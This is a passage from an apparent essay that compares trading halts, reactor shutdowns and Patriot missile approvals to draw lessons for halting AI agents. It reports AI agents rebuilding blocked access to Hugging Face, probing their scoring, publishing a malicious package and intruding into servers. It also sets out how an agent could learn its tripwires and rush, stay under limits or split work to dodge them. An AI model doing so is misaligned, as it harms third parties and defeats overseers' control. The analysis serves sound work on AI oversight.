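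Market experts at an SEC meeting in October 2012 supported kill switches but worried about false stops. BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren't a "big red easy button"* (2012) reports that a Nasdaq executive warned against treating the switches as "the big red easy button". SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, records in its *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology* that panellists wanted several layers of thresholds and time to explain before a switch was triggered. At Knight's average rate of loss, each minute of explanation would have cost the firm $10 million. At the same rate, Knight would have incurred two-thirds of its total loss during OpenAI's half-hour for ruling out an alert.

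### What carries over to AI agents

SMARS was conventional software that had no goal and could not look for another route to the market, so disconnecting it would have ended the problem. Closing one connection may not be enough to stop agents like OpenAI's, which kept rebuilding their access to Hugging Face.

Knight's lesson about where to place a check applies well to AI agents. An AI company can screen the tasks it gives an agent and still miss harm that begins during the run, so it also needs a check where actions leave the test environment. Some such checks don't require understanding the agent's reasoning. Knight's ratio of 4 million trades to 212 customer orders was alarming whatever caused it, and an AI company could similarly cap the number of network connections or new accounts that one task may create.

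A hasty repair is also dangerous in an AI system. Returning to an earlier version changes a running system that staff do not yet understand, even if it feels safe. Disconnecting the system first gives them time to find out what the earlier version will do.

Financial limits work partly because every trade adds to a dollar total, and Knight's losses came from millions of trades that were mostly harmless individually. But an AI agent can do serious damage with a single action, and no limit on volume would have stopped Claude Mythos 5 from publishing its malicious package.

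## Automatic trading halts in stock markets

The control Knight lacked would have worked within one firm, but exchanges can also stop trading for every firm at once. American exchanges have had rules for halting trading automatically since 1988. These rules combine a tripwire with a pre-authorised response. Exchanges time-stamp every trade, so researchers can examine the seconds before and after each halt.

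### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what traders call the flash crash, American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the futures and stock market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, published the official sequence of events 12 days later in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

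Investors were already nervous about European government debt that day, and shortly after 2:30 p.m. prices began falling faster. Sell orders far outnumbered buy orders in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and some active traders partly withdrew. At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contract for five seconds, after which the price rebounded.

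The software, which CME calls stop logic, is designed to prevent a chain reaction of sales. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which become orders to sell when the price falls to a set level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Stop logic pauses trading when the waiting orders would move the price outside a preset range, which for the E-mini was six points in either direction. For example, if the contract stood at 1,100 and the waiting orders would push it to 1,090, the pause would begin before they went through.

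The regulators' staffs wrote only that the price rebounded after the pause, and they warned that further analysis could substantially alter their findings. When the final report came out that autumn, CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said that the pause let traders supply new orders, "ultimately leading to the market rally". The timing fits that claim, but it would also fit a market that was about to recover anyway.

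A single trader who was hedging accounted for about 9 per cent of the contract's volume between 2:32 and 2:51 and kept selling as the price recovered, which suggests that the selling had not simply run out. Buyers must therefore have come back, or other sellers must have left, though this doesn't show that the pause was the reason. The recovery was also incomplete. The *Special Report* by FIA, the futures industry's trade association, records that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal but that far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before.

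The pause did not cover shares. About 14 per cent of securities fell more than 10 per cent below their 2:40 price. Some traded at one penny, because the only bids left were placeholders that market makers had never expected anyone to accept. Trades against such placeholders continued after 2:50. The market-wide halt required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9 per cent, and the rule did not allow that halt after 2:30 anyway.

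Stop logic triggered automatically, but not until about 13 minutes into the steepest part of the fall. Although a tripwire removes the wait for approval, it can still trigger late if its condition is slow to occur.

### Market-wide halts and price bands

The present market-wide rules, which the SEC approved in 2012, have three levels.

| Fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close | Response |
|---|---|
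| 7% | 15-minute halt, at most once a day and only before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 15-minute halt, at most once a day and only before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day, whatever the time |

The exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the steps. Each morning, a central processor of market data calculates the three levels. If the index closed at 6,000 the day before, they are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. From 9:30 a.m., the processor receives a new index value every second. When the index crosses a level, the processor sends an alert, the exchanges stop trading in more than 9,000 securities, and the options markets stop too. After 15 minutes, the exchange that lists each security reopens it with an auction, which gathers buy and sell orders and finds a price at which to match them.

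Separate rules cover single stocks. The SEC introduced trading pauses for them in June 2010 and replaced the pauses with moving price bands in 2012, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. Under the "limit up-limit down" (LULD) Plan, the processors average a stock's trades over the previous five minutes and set a band around that price. The band is 5 per cent either way for large companies and many funds, and 10 per cent for most others. It is wider for shares that cost $3 or less, and for many securities it doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day.

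If a large company's stock has averaged $25, nobody may trade it below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, a 15-second countdown starts. Trading continues normally if buyers accept all the offers at that price or sellers cancel them before the countdown ends. Otherwise, the listing exchange pauses trading in the stock for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five.

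Most disturbances end within the 15-second countdown. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 countdowns in 2025, of which about 11 per cent led to a pause. There were 10,763 pauses, up from 8,787 in 2024, or about one per security per year. An unnecessary five-minute pause does little harm, but this rate would be far too high if each pause closed a stock for a day.

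The exchanges and FINRA propose the thresholds and the SEC approves them beforehand, so nobody has to approve an individual halt. The official inquiry into the crash of October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6 per cent in a day, recommended planning halts in advance instead of leaving markets to the "circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The one remaining discretionary power belongs to the listing exchange, which may pause a stock when its trading looks abnormal and its best bid or offer is outside its band but no countdown has begun.

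### Thresholds that were too low, then too high

A fixed threshold can become outdated as conditions change. The first American rule, in 1988, stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400, which were then falls of 12 and 19 per cent. As share prices rose, the same number of points came to represent a much smaller percentage fall. In January 1997, the exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, or about 5.4 and 8.5 per cent.

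The rule first stopped trading on 27 October 1997, when the Dow was down 350 points at 2:36 p.m. By then, 350 points was only 4.54 per cent, and falls of that size had occurred on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed at 3:06, the index fell another 200 points to the second trigger, and by 3:30 the market had closed for the day. The consensus afterwards was that setting the two triggers so close together, and the prospect of an early close, may have added to the selling after the first halt.

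In 1998, the exchanges changed the thresholds for halting trading to falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The fall in the flash crash was too small to reach the lowest of these, so in 2012 the exchanges lowered them to 7, 13 and 20 per cent. They also switched from the Dow's 30 companies to the S&P 500, and began recalculating the levels daily instead of quarterly. Each correction followed an event that showed the previous setting was wrong. AI companies that fix stop thresholds in advance should probably expect to revise them in the same way, since they have far less history to work from.

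### 1,278 halts on 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, American markets fell sharply at the opening on fears about the Chinese economy, and exchanges paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times, about 30 times the daily average in 2025. An SEC commissioner cited an estimate that exchange-traded funds accounted for about 85 per cent of the day's halts, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

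An exchange-traded fund is a share in a basket of other securities. Its price normally stays near the basket's value because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, safeguards meant to prevent a sell-off kept nearly half the securities that the funds held from trading at the opening on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* explains that without those prices the funds fell rapidly, which set off another safeguard, the trading pauses.

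This cannot be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq-listed companies also swung violently. According to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, the SEC staff's report also blamed opening procedures and trading rules more generally. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that exchanges differed in when and how they responded.

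The pauses began automatically, so slow officials did not cause these failures. The bands relied on fund prices that had diverged from the value of the underlying shares, so the main problem was missing information. A pause could give traders time to look for the right price, but not the prices of shares that hadn't started trading.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced market-wide halts at the start of January 2016. A 5 per cent move in its main index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move ended trading for the day. The index fell far enough to trigger both halts on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the mechanism that evening.

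Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, examined both days and found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment, and added to volatility and speculation. They point out that individual investors dominate Chinese trading, so the results may not apply to markets where large institutions do most of the trading.

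The gap between the two levels was only two percentage points, compared with six in the United States. After the first halt, investors who feared the market would close for the day had little room left to sell. The American exchanges had suspected the same problem in 1997, when their two triggers were about three points apart.

### Four halts in March 2020

As the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the American 7 per cent rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

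| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March, the halt began one second after the opening, before most companies in the index had completed their opening auctions. The index's publisher had started using prices from all exchanges after August 2015, which probably helped the circuit breaker detect the fall even though so many auctions were incomplete.

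The same events give an unusually clean measure of human delay. CME did not receive the automatic halt messages, so its staff stopped trading in stock-index futures by hand. As each halt approached, the NYSE opened a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators, so CME's staff were already on the line. They also did not have to decide whether to stop trading. It still took them about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded during those delays. An organisation that has to interpret an alert and find someone with the authority to act will rarely be that fast.

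The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Price swings subsided after trading reopened, and every stock in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. These facts are better evidence of how the system operated than of whether the halts calmed the market, because markets can also settle without a halt. The group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so it was assessing its members' own rules.

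*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger method, comparing changes around the halts with changes in a comparison group. It reports that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading reopened. But trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most, and it concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market overall. The choice of comparison group matters a great deal because the rule stopped all American stocks at once and left none trading normally.

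### Whether an approaching threshold speeds up selling

The magnet effect is the suspected tendency of a trading-halt threshold to draw prices towards it. Suppose an investor needs to sell shares today. Selling in a hurry would lose 0.3 per cent of their value, while being locked in by a halt would lose 2 per cent on average, so the investor should hurry once the chance of a halt passes 15 per cent. That chance might be only 5 per cent when the index is down 4 per cent, which makes waiting sensible, but rise to 40 per cent when the index is down 6.5 per cent, which makes selling sensible. Each hurried sale pushes the index lower and raises the chance of a halt for everybody else.

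Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, model this in full. Investors in the model trade continuously to share risk, and the more optimistic ones borrow to hold extra stock. They couldn't reduce their holdings during a halt if prices fell, so they cut their borrowing beforehand. They sell shares to more cautious investors, who will buy only at a lower price. As prices near the threshold, volatility rises steeply, trading surges and large falls become more likely than large gains. In an earlier version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) showed that the rule therefore makes prices more likely to reach the threshold. The rule can still leave investors better or worse off overall.

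*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) also models a price that responds to the expected chance of a halt. Both models depend on investors knowing the threshold and acting before the market reaches it.

Chen and colleagues report that their empirical analysis supports the model's predictions. Any such analysis is difficult because a market near a 7 per cent loss is already in turmoil, and frightened investors sell quickly with or without a threshold. Isolating the threshold's effect would require a comparison with equally bad days without a nearby threshold, and the S&P 500 has fallen 7 per cent or more within a day only 16 times since 1962. Three of the four halts in March 2020 also came within six minutes of the opening, after heavy overnight losses. The index approached the threshold gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours. It is therefore easier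 to find selling that fits a magnet effect than to show that the threshold caused it.

Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), an industry body, found evidence on the other side when they studied trades and quotes around the March 2020 halts. Just before a halt, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading rather than rush to sell. After trading resumed, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative.

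The MWCB Working Group rejected the magnet effect at 7 and 13 per cent for a different reason. On 11 March 2020, the index fell 6.07 per cent but did not reach 7, and on the days with halts it kept falling afterwards and settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. But a magnet effect concerns how quickly prices fall before a halt, so where they settle afterwards is weak evidence about it. The fall on 11 March is more relevant, though it is only one day. In 2016, an SEC advisory subcommittee had interpreted the Chinese evidence as supporting a magnet effect and recommended raising the first American threshold to 10 per cent. The one person who belonged to both groups changed their view after March 2020.

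The magnet effect is probably strongest when a second threshold is close and would end trading for the day, as in China. A 15-minute halt gives investors less reason to rush to sell, because trading resumes soon. This explanation would reconcile much of the evidence, but nobody has tested it by changing only the rules. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares falling markets to bank runs and describes circuit breakers as poorly understood, with no clear guide to the best design.

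### Length of pause, restart and coordination

American exchanges have changed the length of their halts several times. They cut the hour-long halt of 1988 to 30 minutes in 1996, because better technology let exchanges and brokers handle a surge in orders sooner. In 1998, they brought back a one-hour halt for a 10 per cent fall before 2 p.m. and a two-hour halt for a 20 per cent fall before 1 p.m. After the flash crash, they set the halt at 15 minutes for the two lower levels. A five-second pause was enough for trading programs to return to the E-mini in 2010, but it is too short for people to absorb news. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a major event. A longer pause gives people more time to think but also increases investors' incentive to sell before it starts.

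An extra check before trading restarts may also prevent repeated halts. Some exchanges limit how far the price can move in a reopening auction, and extend the auction if orders would match outside that range. In March 2020, NYSE Arca and Cboe BZX did this, but Nasdaq did not. Funds without such an extension were more likely to be paused again within half an hour of reopening, though this wasn't a controlled comparison because the exchanges list different funds. Nasdaq has since adopted the procedure.

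A halt at one venue may move trading to others. On 6 May 2010, the NYSE slowed trading in some stocks while other exchanges continued normally. Some observers thought the slowdown sent sell orders to venues with fewer buyers and made price falls worse, while others thought it attracted buyers and reduced the falls. The regulators' preliminary report left the question open. Market-wide halts avoid this problem by stopping trading at every venue, but it can return when trading resumes. In March 2020, exchanges reopened at noticeably different times after such halts.

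Halting all trading at once can also remove useful information. Until October 2020, stock-index futures could fall no more than 5 per cent overnight, so traders couldn't see whether the market was heading for the 7 per cent halt at the opening. CME widened the limit to 7 per cent and now reopens these futures five minutes before shares, so traders can see a futures price before share trading resumes.

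The exchanges are now making the same choices for overnight trading. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), published in June, they propose fixed price bands of 20 per cent for most stocks between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. If an exchange halted a stock during those hours, trading in it would not resume until the overnight session ended. The exchanges accept that this could delay legitimate price changes, but consider protection from erroneous trades more important when few people are trading. They plan to collect data and replace the bands with a more permanent design.

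### If an AI system learns where the tripwire is

Research on trading halts does not test AI agents, so applying it to them is an inference. Traders know exactly where the thresholds are and change their behaviour as prices approach them. An AI system that could work out where its own tripwires are might also change its behaviour near them. It is plausible that an AI system would try to learn how its monitor works, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn about the scoring they thought they would face.

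An agent that expects a shutdown after its hundredth network connection might rush, and copy the data it wants at the ninetieth. This would resemble the magnet effect, and would leave staff less time to respond than if there were no tripwire. The agent might also stay just below the limit, or divide the work among several agents that each make 60 connections. Dividing the work is less useful to traders, because the market-wide rule measures everybody's trades together. A limit on the combined activity of related runs would work more like the market's rule.

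The comparison with AI agents is imperfect. Traders rush because a halt could cost them money, whereas an agent would rush only if it was trying to finish something a shutdown would prevent. Exchanges also publish their thresholds so that thousands of firms can prepare, and the MWCB Working Group says this familiarity made the later halts in March 2020 go more smoothly. An AI company has no similar reason to tell an agent its exact limits, though its staff need to know them, and an agent that repeatedly tests its surroundings might discover them anyway.

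A trading halt can help even if nobody works out why prices fell, because buyers may return during the pause. But an AI agent that resumes after 15 minutes will probably carry on as before unless someone has changed something, such as its access or its task.

Single-stock price bands suggest a better defence against rushing to act before a halt than a tripwire alone. During the 15-second countdown to a halt, exchanges refuse any trade outside the band, so a panicked seller gains nothing by offering a lower price. An AI company could similarly block irreversible actions throughout a run and use its tripwire to decide when to end the run. An agent that anticipated the shutdown could then rush only actions that staff can undo.

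## Automatic shutdown of nuclear reactors

Designers of nuclear power plants decide in advance which emergency responses must start automatically and which can wait for a person. As a rule, they automate any response needed within about half an hour. The most urgent is shutting down the reactor, which engineers call a trip or a scram. Unlike a trading halt, which ends after a fixed time, a reactor shutdown lasts until managers approve a restart, and they can approve it too soon even when the shutdown came in time.

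### Voting sensors and falling rods

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electrical power holds neutron-absorbing control rods above the core. Cutting the power releases the rods, and gravity pulls them into the core within seconds, which ends the chain reaction. Engineers call the design fail-safe because a power failure shuts the reactor down.

Several sensors measure each important quantity, such as the reactor's pressure. Under two-out-of-four voting, the protection system starts a shutdown when any two of four sensors show that the quantity has crossed its limit. It does this by opening circuit breakers that cut the power to the control rods.

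Suppose that each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of missing a real danger and a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm during a quiet period, and that the sensors fail independently of one another.

| Votes needed to trip | Chance of a false stop | Chance of a missed stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 of 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
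| 2 of 4 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 252,000 |

When two of four sensors must vote to stop the reactor, the system misses a real danger only if at least three sensors miss it. If each sensor has a chance q of missing the danger, the chance of a missed stop is 4q³(1 − q) + q⁴, or about 4 in a million for q = 0.01. If false alarms are as likely as misses, a false stop is much more likely than a missed one because it takes only two false alarms. Requiring three votes would swap the two probabilities, which would make sense only if a false stop did more harm than a missed one. Two-out-of-four voting also lets staff remove one sensor for testing and still have two-out-of-three voting.

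These numbers depend heavily on the sensors failing independently. If 5 per cent of each sensor's misses came from a shared cause that made all four fail at once, the chance of a missed stop would rise to about 1 in 2,000, more than a hundred times higher. A fifth sensor of the same type would hardly help. Digital protection systems have a similar weakness, because identical software can put the same hidden defect in every channel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) covers this problem in its *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024).

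### The 30-minute convention

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in the UK, expects safety systems to start automatically if a fault needs a response in less than about 30 minutes, and then to keep the plant safe for about that long without human help. According to ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the 30 minutes are not based on a systematic analysis of how long operators need. ONR assumes that people make the most mistakes just after an emergency begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and don't yet understand what is happening. The rule gives designers a reason to build systems that can run without operators, for instance with enough cooling water that nobody has to add more early on.

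Regulators measure the operators' half-hour from different points. The association of western European regulators counts from the fault, whereas ONR counts from when operators receive an indication that the plant needs a safety system. Under ONR's definition, a sensor's delay doesn't count towards the half-hour, just as detection time doesn't count towards decision latency. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

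During the half-hour, operators may still start a safety system before it starts automatically, or step in if it fails. But the design should prevent them from cancelling a safety system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it.

The NRC's *Item B-17*, a study of whether to automate more of the operators' work, assumed for planning purposes that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. The NRC estimated in 1982 that more automation would cost about $72 million across 143 plants. It closed the question in 2000 without new requirements because it considered better training, improved emergency procedures and safety reviews of each plant sufficient.

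### Time available and time needed

American reactor designers can rely on an operator for a safety task if they show that the operator has enough time to do it. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984, since updated) set criteria for deciding which actions operators could perform and which had to be automatic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Evaluating Credited Manual Operator Actions* (2016) requires the time available to exceed the time operators need by a margin that allows for uncertainty. One acceptable margin is the longest time it would take to recover from any single plausible operator mistake.

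Boron dilution is an example. Boron in the cooling water absorbs neutrons and helps keep a shut-down reactor from restarting. If plain water leaks in and dilutes the boron, the chain reaction could restart. An industry paper that the NRC (2008) published with its staff's comments cites a requirement of 15 minutes between the alarm and the point where the reactor could restart. The paper also describes a standard method that allows at least one minute for each separate operation of the controls. The other times in this table are invented.

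| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Work out what the alarm means | 5 |
| Operate three controls | 3 |
| Time needed | 8 |
| Recover from closing the wrong valve | 4 |
| Time needed plus margin | 12 |
| Time available | 15 |

The action passes with three minutes to spare. If working out the problem took nine minutes instead of five, the total would be 16 minutes, and the designer would have to find a quicker method or consider automating the task. The NRC's reviewers would look closely at this case anyway, because the time available exceeds the time needed by less than 30 minutes.

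The time for interpretation is the hardest to estimate. The industry paper proposed allowing about a minute where alarms were distinctive and operators had trained for them. The NRC's staff objected that instant diagnosis "does not seem realistic", because an accident combined with a failure of the digital controls would set off a cascade of alarms.

The NRC therefore wants designers to test their estimates with real crews on a full simulator. The crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and the slowest crew must finish with the margin to spare. In the boron example, the average could be at most eight minutes, and every crew would have to finish in under 11. An AI company could test its on-call teams in the same way, with realistic alerts at night and at weekends. A good average would not be enough if one team regularly took too long.

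### Two failed shutdowns at Salem

In February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey was returning to full power after refuelling. Early on 25 February, the water level fell too low in one of its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The protection system correctly sent a signal to shut down the reactor, but neither of the two circuit breakers opened, although opening either one would have been enough. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later, according to answers that the NRC (1983) sent to Senator Joseph Biden.

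The same failure had happened 50 hours earlier, and nobody had noticed.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 February, 9:56 p.m. | Both breakers ignore an automatic trip signal, and operators trip the reactor by hand 3.6 seconds later |
| 23 February, afternoon | The assistant general manager approves a restart |
| 25 February, 12:21 a.m. | Both breakers fail again, and operators trip the reactor by hand after about 25 seconds |
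| About 30 minutes later | Operators realise that the protection system failed |
| About two hours after the failure | Technicians find the fault in the breakers |
| 26 February | After questions from the NRC, staff re-examine the records and discover the first failure |

On 22 February, a supervisor had ordered a manual trip because an electrical fault had cut power to important equipment. By coincidence, the automatic signal came at almost the same moment, so staff believed the automatic system had shut the reactor down.

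Neither event threatened the public, because the reactor was at no more than 20 per cent power. At full power, the most demanding case would have been a complete loss of the water supply to the steam generators. The NRC calculated that a manual trip within about 75 seconds would then have kept the pressure near normal. A trip within about 90 seconds would have kept it low enough that emergency cooling could be expected to work, but a later one would have done little to reduce the peak. The NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) records that when the agency's staff walked through the emergency steps in the control room, they found that an operator could complete them all in under half a minute, about a minute before the 90-second limit.

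The operators at Salem were therefore fast enough, but they had less time to spare than it appears from these numbers. On 22 February, the operator accidentally pulled the handle off the trip switch and had to put it back. On 25 February, the operators did not understand or trust the indicators that showed a trip was due, so they checked the state of the plant before acting. Under the method in the 2008 industry paper, a minute to recognise the alarm and another to operate the switch would already exceed the 90 seconds available, so a designer using that method could not have relied on operators for this trip.

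The operators also depended on equipment that the automatic system did not use. The automatic signal cut power to a relay in each breaker, which should have released a latch and opened the breaker. Friction held the latch in place in both breakers, and the design, though safe against a loss of power, did not prevent this. The manual switch also activated a separate relay, which opened the breakers. If the switch had worked only through the first relay, the operators might have had to send someone to the breakers, about a minute away.

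### Why the plant restarted

Salem's staff reviewed the first shutdown before restarting the reactor. They had a computer printout showing that the breakers had opened only after the manual signal, but they used it to check the order of events and did not look at the intervals between them. No procedure required them to check the intervals. They concentrated on the electrical problems, which they believed they had solved.

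A faster decision would only have restarted the reactor sooner. If the managers had understood the 3.6-second gap, they would have had good reason to keep the reactor off, even with the same approval process. Missing information therefore explains the restart better than latency does, although the staff already had the missing fact on a printout. OpenAI's restart on 7 July 2026 similarly followed repairs to the faults its leaders knew about.

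Salem's operator also had earlier warnings. One breaker at the neighbouring Unit 2 failed in August 1982, and one failed there again in January 1983. After the January failure, staff serviced the Unit 1 breakers, which had received no preventive maintenance since their installation in 1976, but neither they nor the manufacturer's representative who helped them knew about the manufacturer's 1974 advice on lubrication. Both Unit 1 breakers then worked properly on 20 February, two days before they failed, but a successful test was weak evidence of reliability because the breakers stuck only some of the time.

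The case also shows how badly a calculation can mislead when failures are not independent. An earlier government study had estimated the chance of a failed shutdown at about 3.6 in 100,000 per attempt. If the two Salem failures had been independent, the chance of both would have been about 1 in 770 million. But the breakers shared a design and a history of poor maintenance, and nobody had repaired them after the first failure. The NRC noted that including Salem would roughly double its general estimate, and acknowledged that the risk could vary more between plants than its studies had suggested.

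The NRC proposed an $850,000 penalty and blamed management for not being involved enough. Its records do not suggest that managers restarted the reactor knowing about the breaker failure. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky did not share the other commissioners' confidence that they had found and resolved the underlying causes.

Afterwards, the NRC required operators to trip the reactor as soon as the control room indicators showed that a trip was due, without first assessing the whole plant. It accepted that this might cause some unnecessary shutdowns, which it expected to be rare. The NRC also made restarting harder. The operations manager could approve a restart only if a review had established the cause of the shutdown and confirmed that all equipment had worked as designed. Otherwise, a safety committee had to investigate and the general manager had to decide whether to restart. A specialist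 who knew how quickly the equipment should respond also had to read the printout.

The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) called for other plants to conduct similar reviews before restarting after an unplanned shutdown. It also called for plants with such breakers to have the automatic signal activate the second relay, so that a single jammed part could no longer block an automatic trip.

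### Operators against the machine at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut down automatically as intended, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. The operators saw a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure, and concluded that the system held too much water. Within about three minutes they had cut back the emergency flow, although the reactor was actually losing water. They took more than two hours to close off the leak, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been minor if the operators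 had left the emergency cooling on.

The operators decided quickly to cut the flow, but the decision was wrong, so deciding faster would not have helped. They had no direct measurement of the water around the core, and their training had taught them to worry about an overfull pressuriser. A rule like ONR's, which keeps operators from interfering with a working safety system, is meant to prevent such mistakes.

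Locking operators out altogether would be dangerous, though. If the emergency pumps start by mistake while a reactor is running normally, they can overfill the pressuriser and force water through its safety valves, one of which may then stick open. The 2008 industry paper lists this as a case where operators may have less than ten minutes to stop the pumps. Stopping them is then the right decision, so operators need to know whether the automatic system started for a good reason. ONR's rule allows for this by protecting only correct safety actions.

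The same problem would arise if an AI company's monitor automatically ended an agent's run and an engineer thought it was a false alarm. The company could let any engineer stop a run but require a second person, looking at separate evidence, to approve overriding an automatic stop. This would prolong some false stops, which would be a reasonable trade for a test run but a poor one for an agent operating a hospital's systems.

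### A safe state to stop in

Nuclear engineers can set these rules because they know well how reactors fail. A dangerous reactor shows physical signs, such as rising pressure, and engineers can calculate that operators have about 90 seconds to respond. AI companies have no comparable measurement to warn them that an agent is about to break into another company's servers. They have to infer the danger from the agent's actions and reasoning, and they have few past incidents to help them estimate how long they have to respond.

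Voting among AI monitors could also give false confidence. Three more copies of the Anthropic monitor that classified the Mythos 5 intrusion as a permitted exercise would probably have made the same mistake. A better design would follow the principle of the second relay at Salem and combine checks that fail for different reasons, such as a classifier that reads the agent's commands and a simple block on connections outside the test network.

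Automatic shutdown also requires a safe state, one that staff can maintain and in which the system does no further harm. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who may not need the full 30 minutes because stopping the crane makes it safe. A reactor is harder to make safe because it needs cooling as well as inserted rods. Just after a trip, radioactive decay still produces roughly 6 per cent of the reactor's full heat. Without enough cooling, the core can melt even after a successful trip, as it did at Three Mile Island.

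An AI agent in a sealed test is more like the crane, because stopping it is enough. But if an agent has already deleted records or shared stolen passwords, staff also need to restore the records or revoke the passwords.

Developers can make it easier to stop an agent safely by controlling the order of its steps. For example, if an agent moving records may delete an original only after a separate program has checked the copy, staff can halt the agent at any point without losing a record. This is harder when the agent chooses its own steps, because developers can't list in advance every state in which someone might need to stop it.

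## Patriot missile batteries and rapid approval of targets

An operator who doubts a reactor can usually shut it down and investigate afterwards, but an air defence crew has no safe option, because firing may kill an allied pilot and holding fire may let a missile through. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 within 11 days, killing three airmen.

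### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two operators watch the screens. The radar follows each object it detects as a "track". The battery's computer classifies the track by its flight path and other characteristics, for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The computer also tries to establish who the object belongs to, partly through IFF (identification friend or foe), in which the battery sends a coded radio signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The identification categories in the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) include several kinds of friend as well as "unknown" and "hostile".

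Operators choose how much of the rest to leave to the computer. In semi-automatic mode, the computer finds and processes targets, but an operator has to select each one and fire. In automatic mode, the system selects targets and fires unless an operator overrides it. Operators can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that designers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot and similar systems. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, so the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army changed this policy after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi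 ballistic missiles.

Ballistic missiles leave a Patriot crew little alternative to approving targets quickly. A missile falling at 1,500 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in ten seconds, and the calculations needed to intercept it are too many and too fast for a person to take part in. The crew can still check whether a track makes sense, but it has only seconds to do so.

### The Tornado that looked like a missile

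Early on 23 March 2003, a Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent to an air base in Kuwait. Its descent matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and a nearby Patriot battery's screens showed such a missile heading straight for the crew. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no answer, so the crew fired. The rules of engagement allowed this in self-defence, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The American Forces Press Service reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) that US investigators found no negligence.

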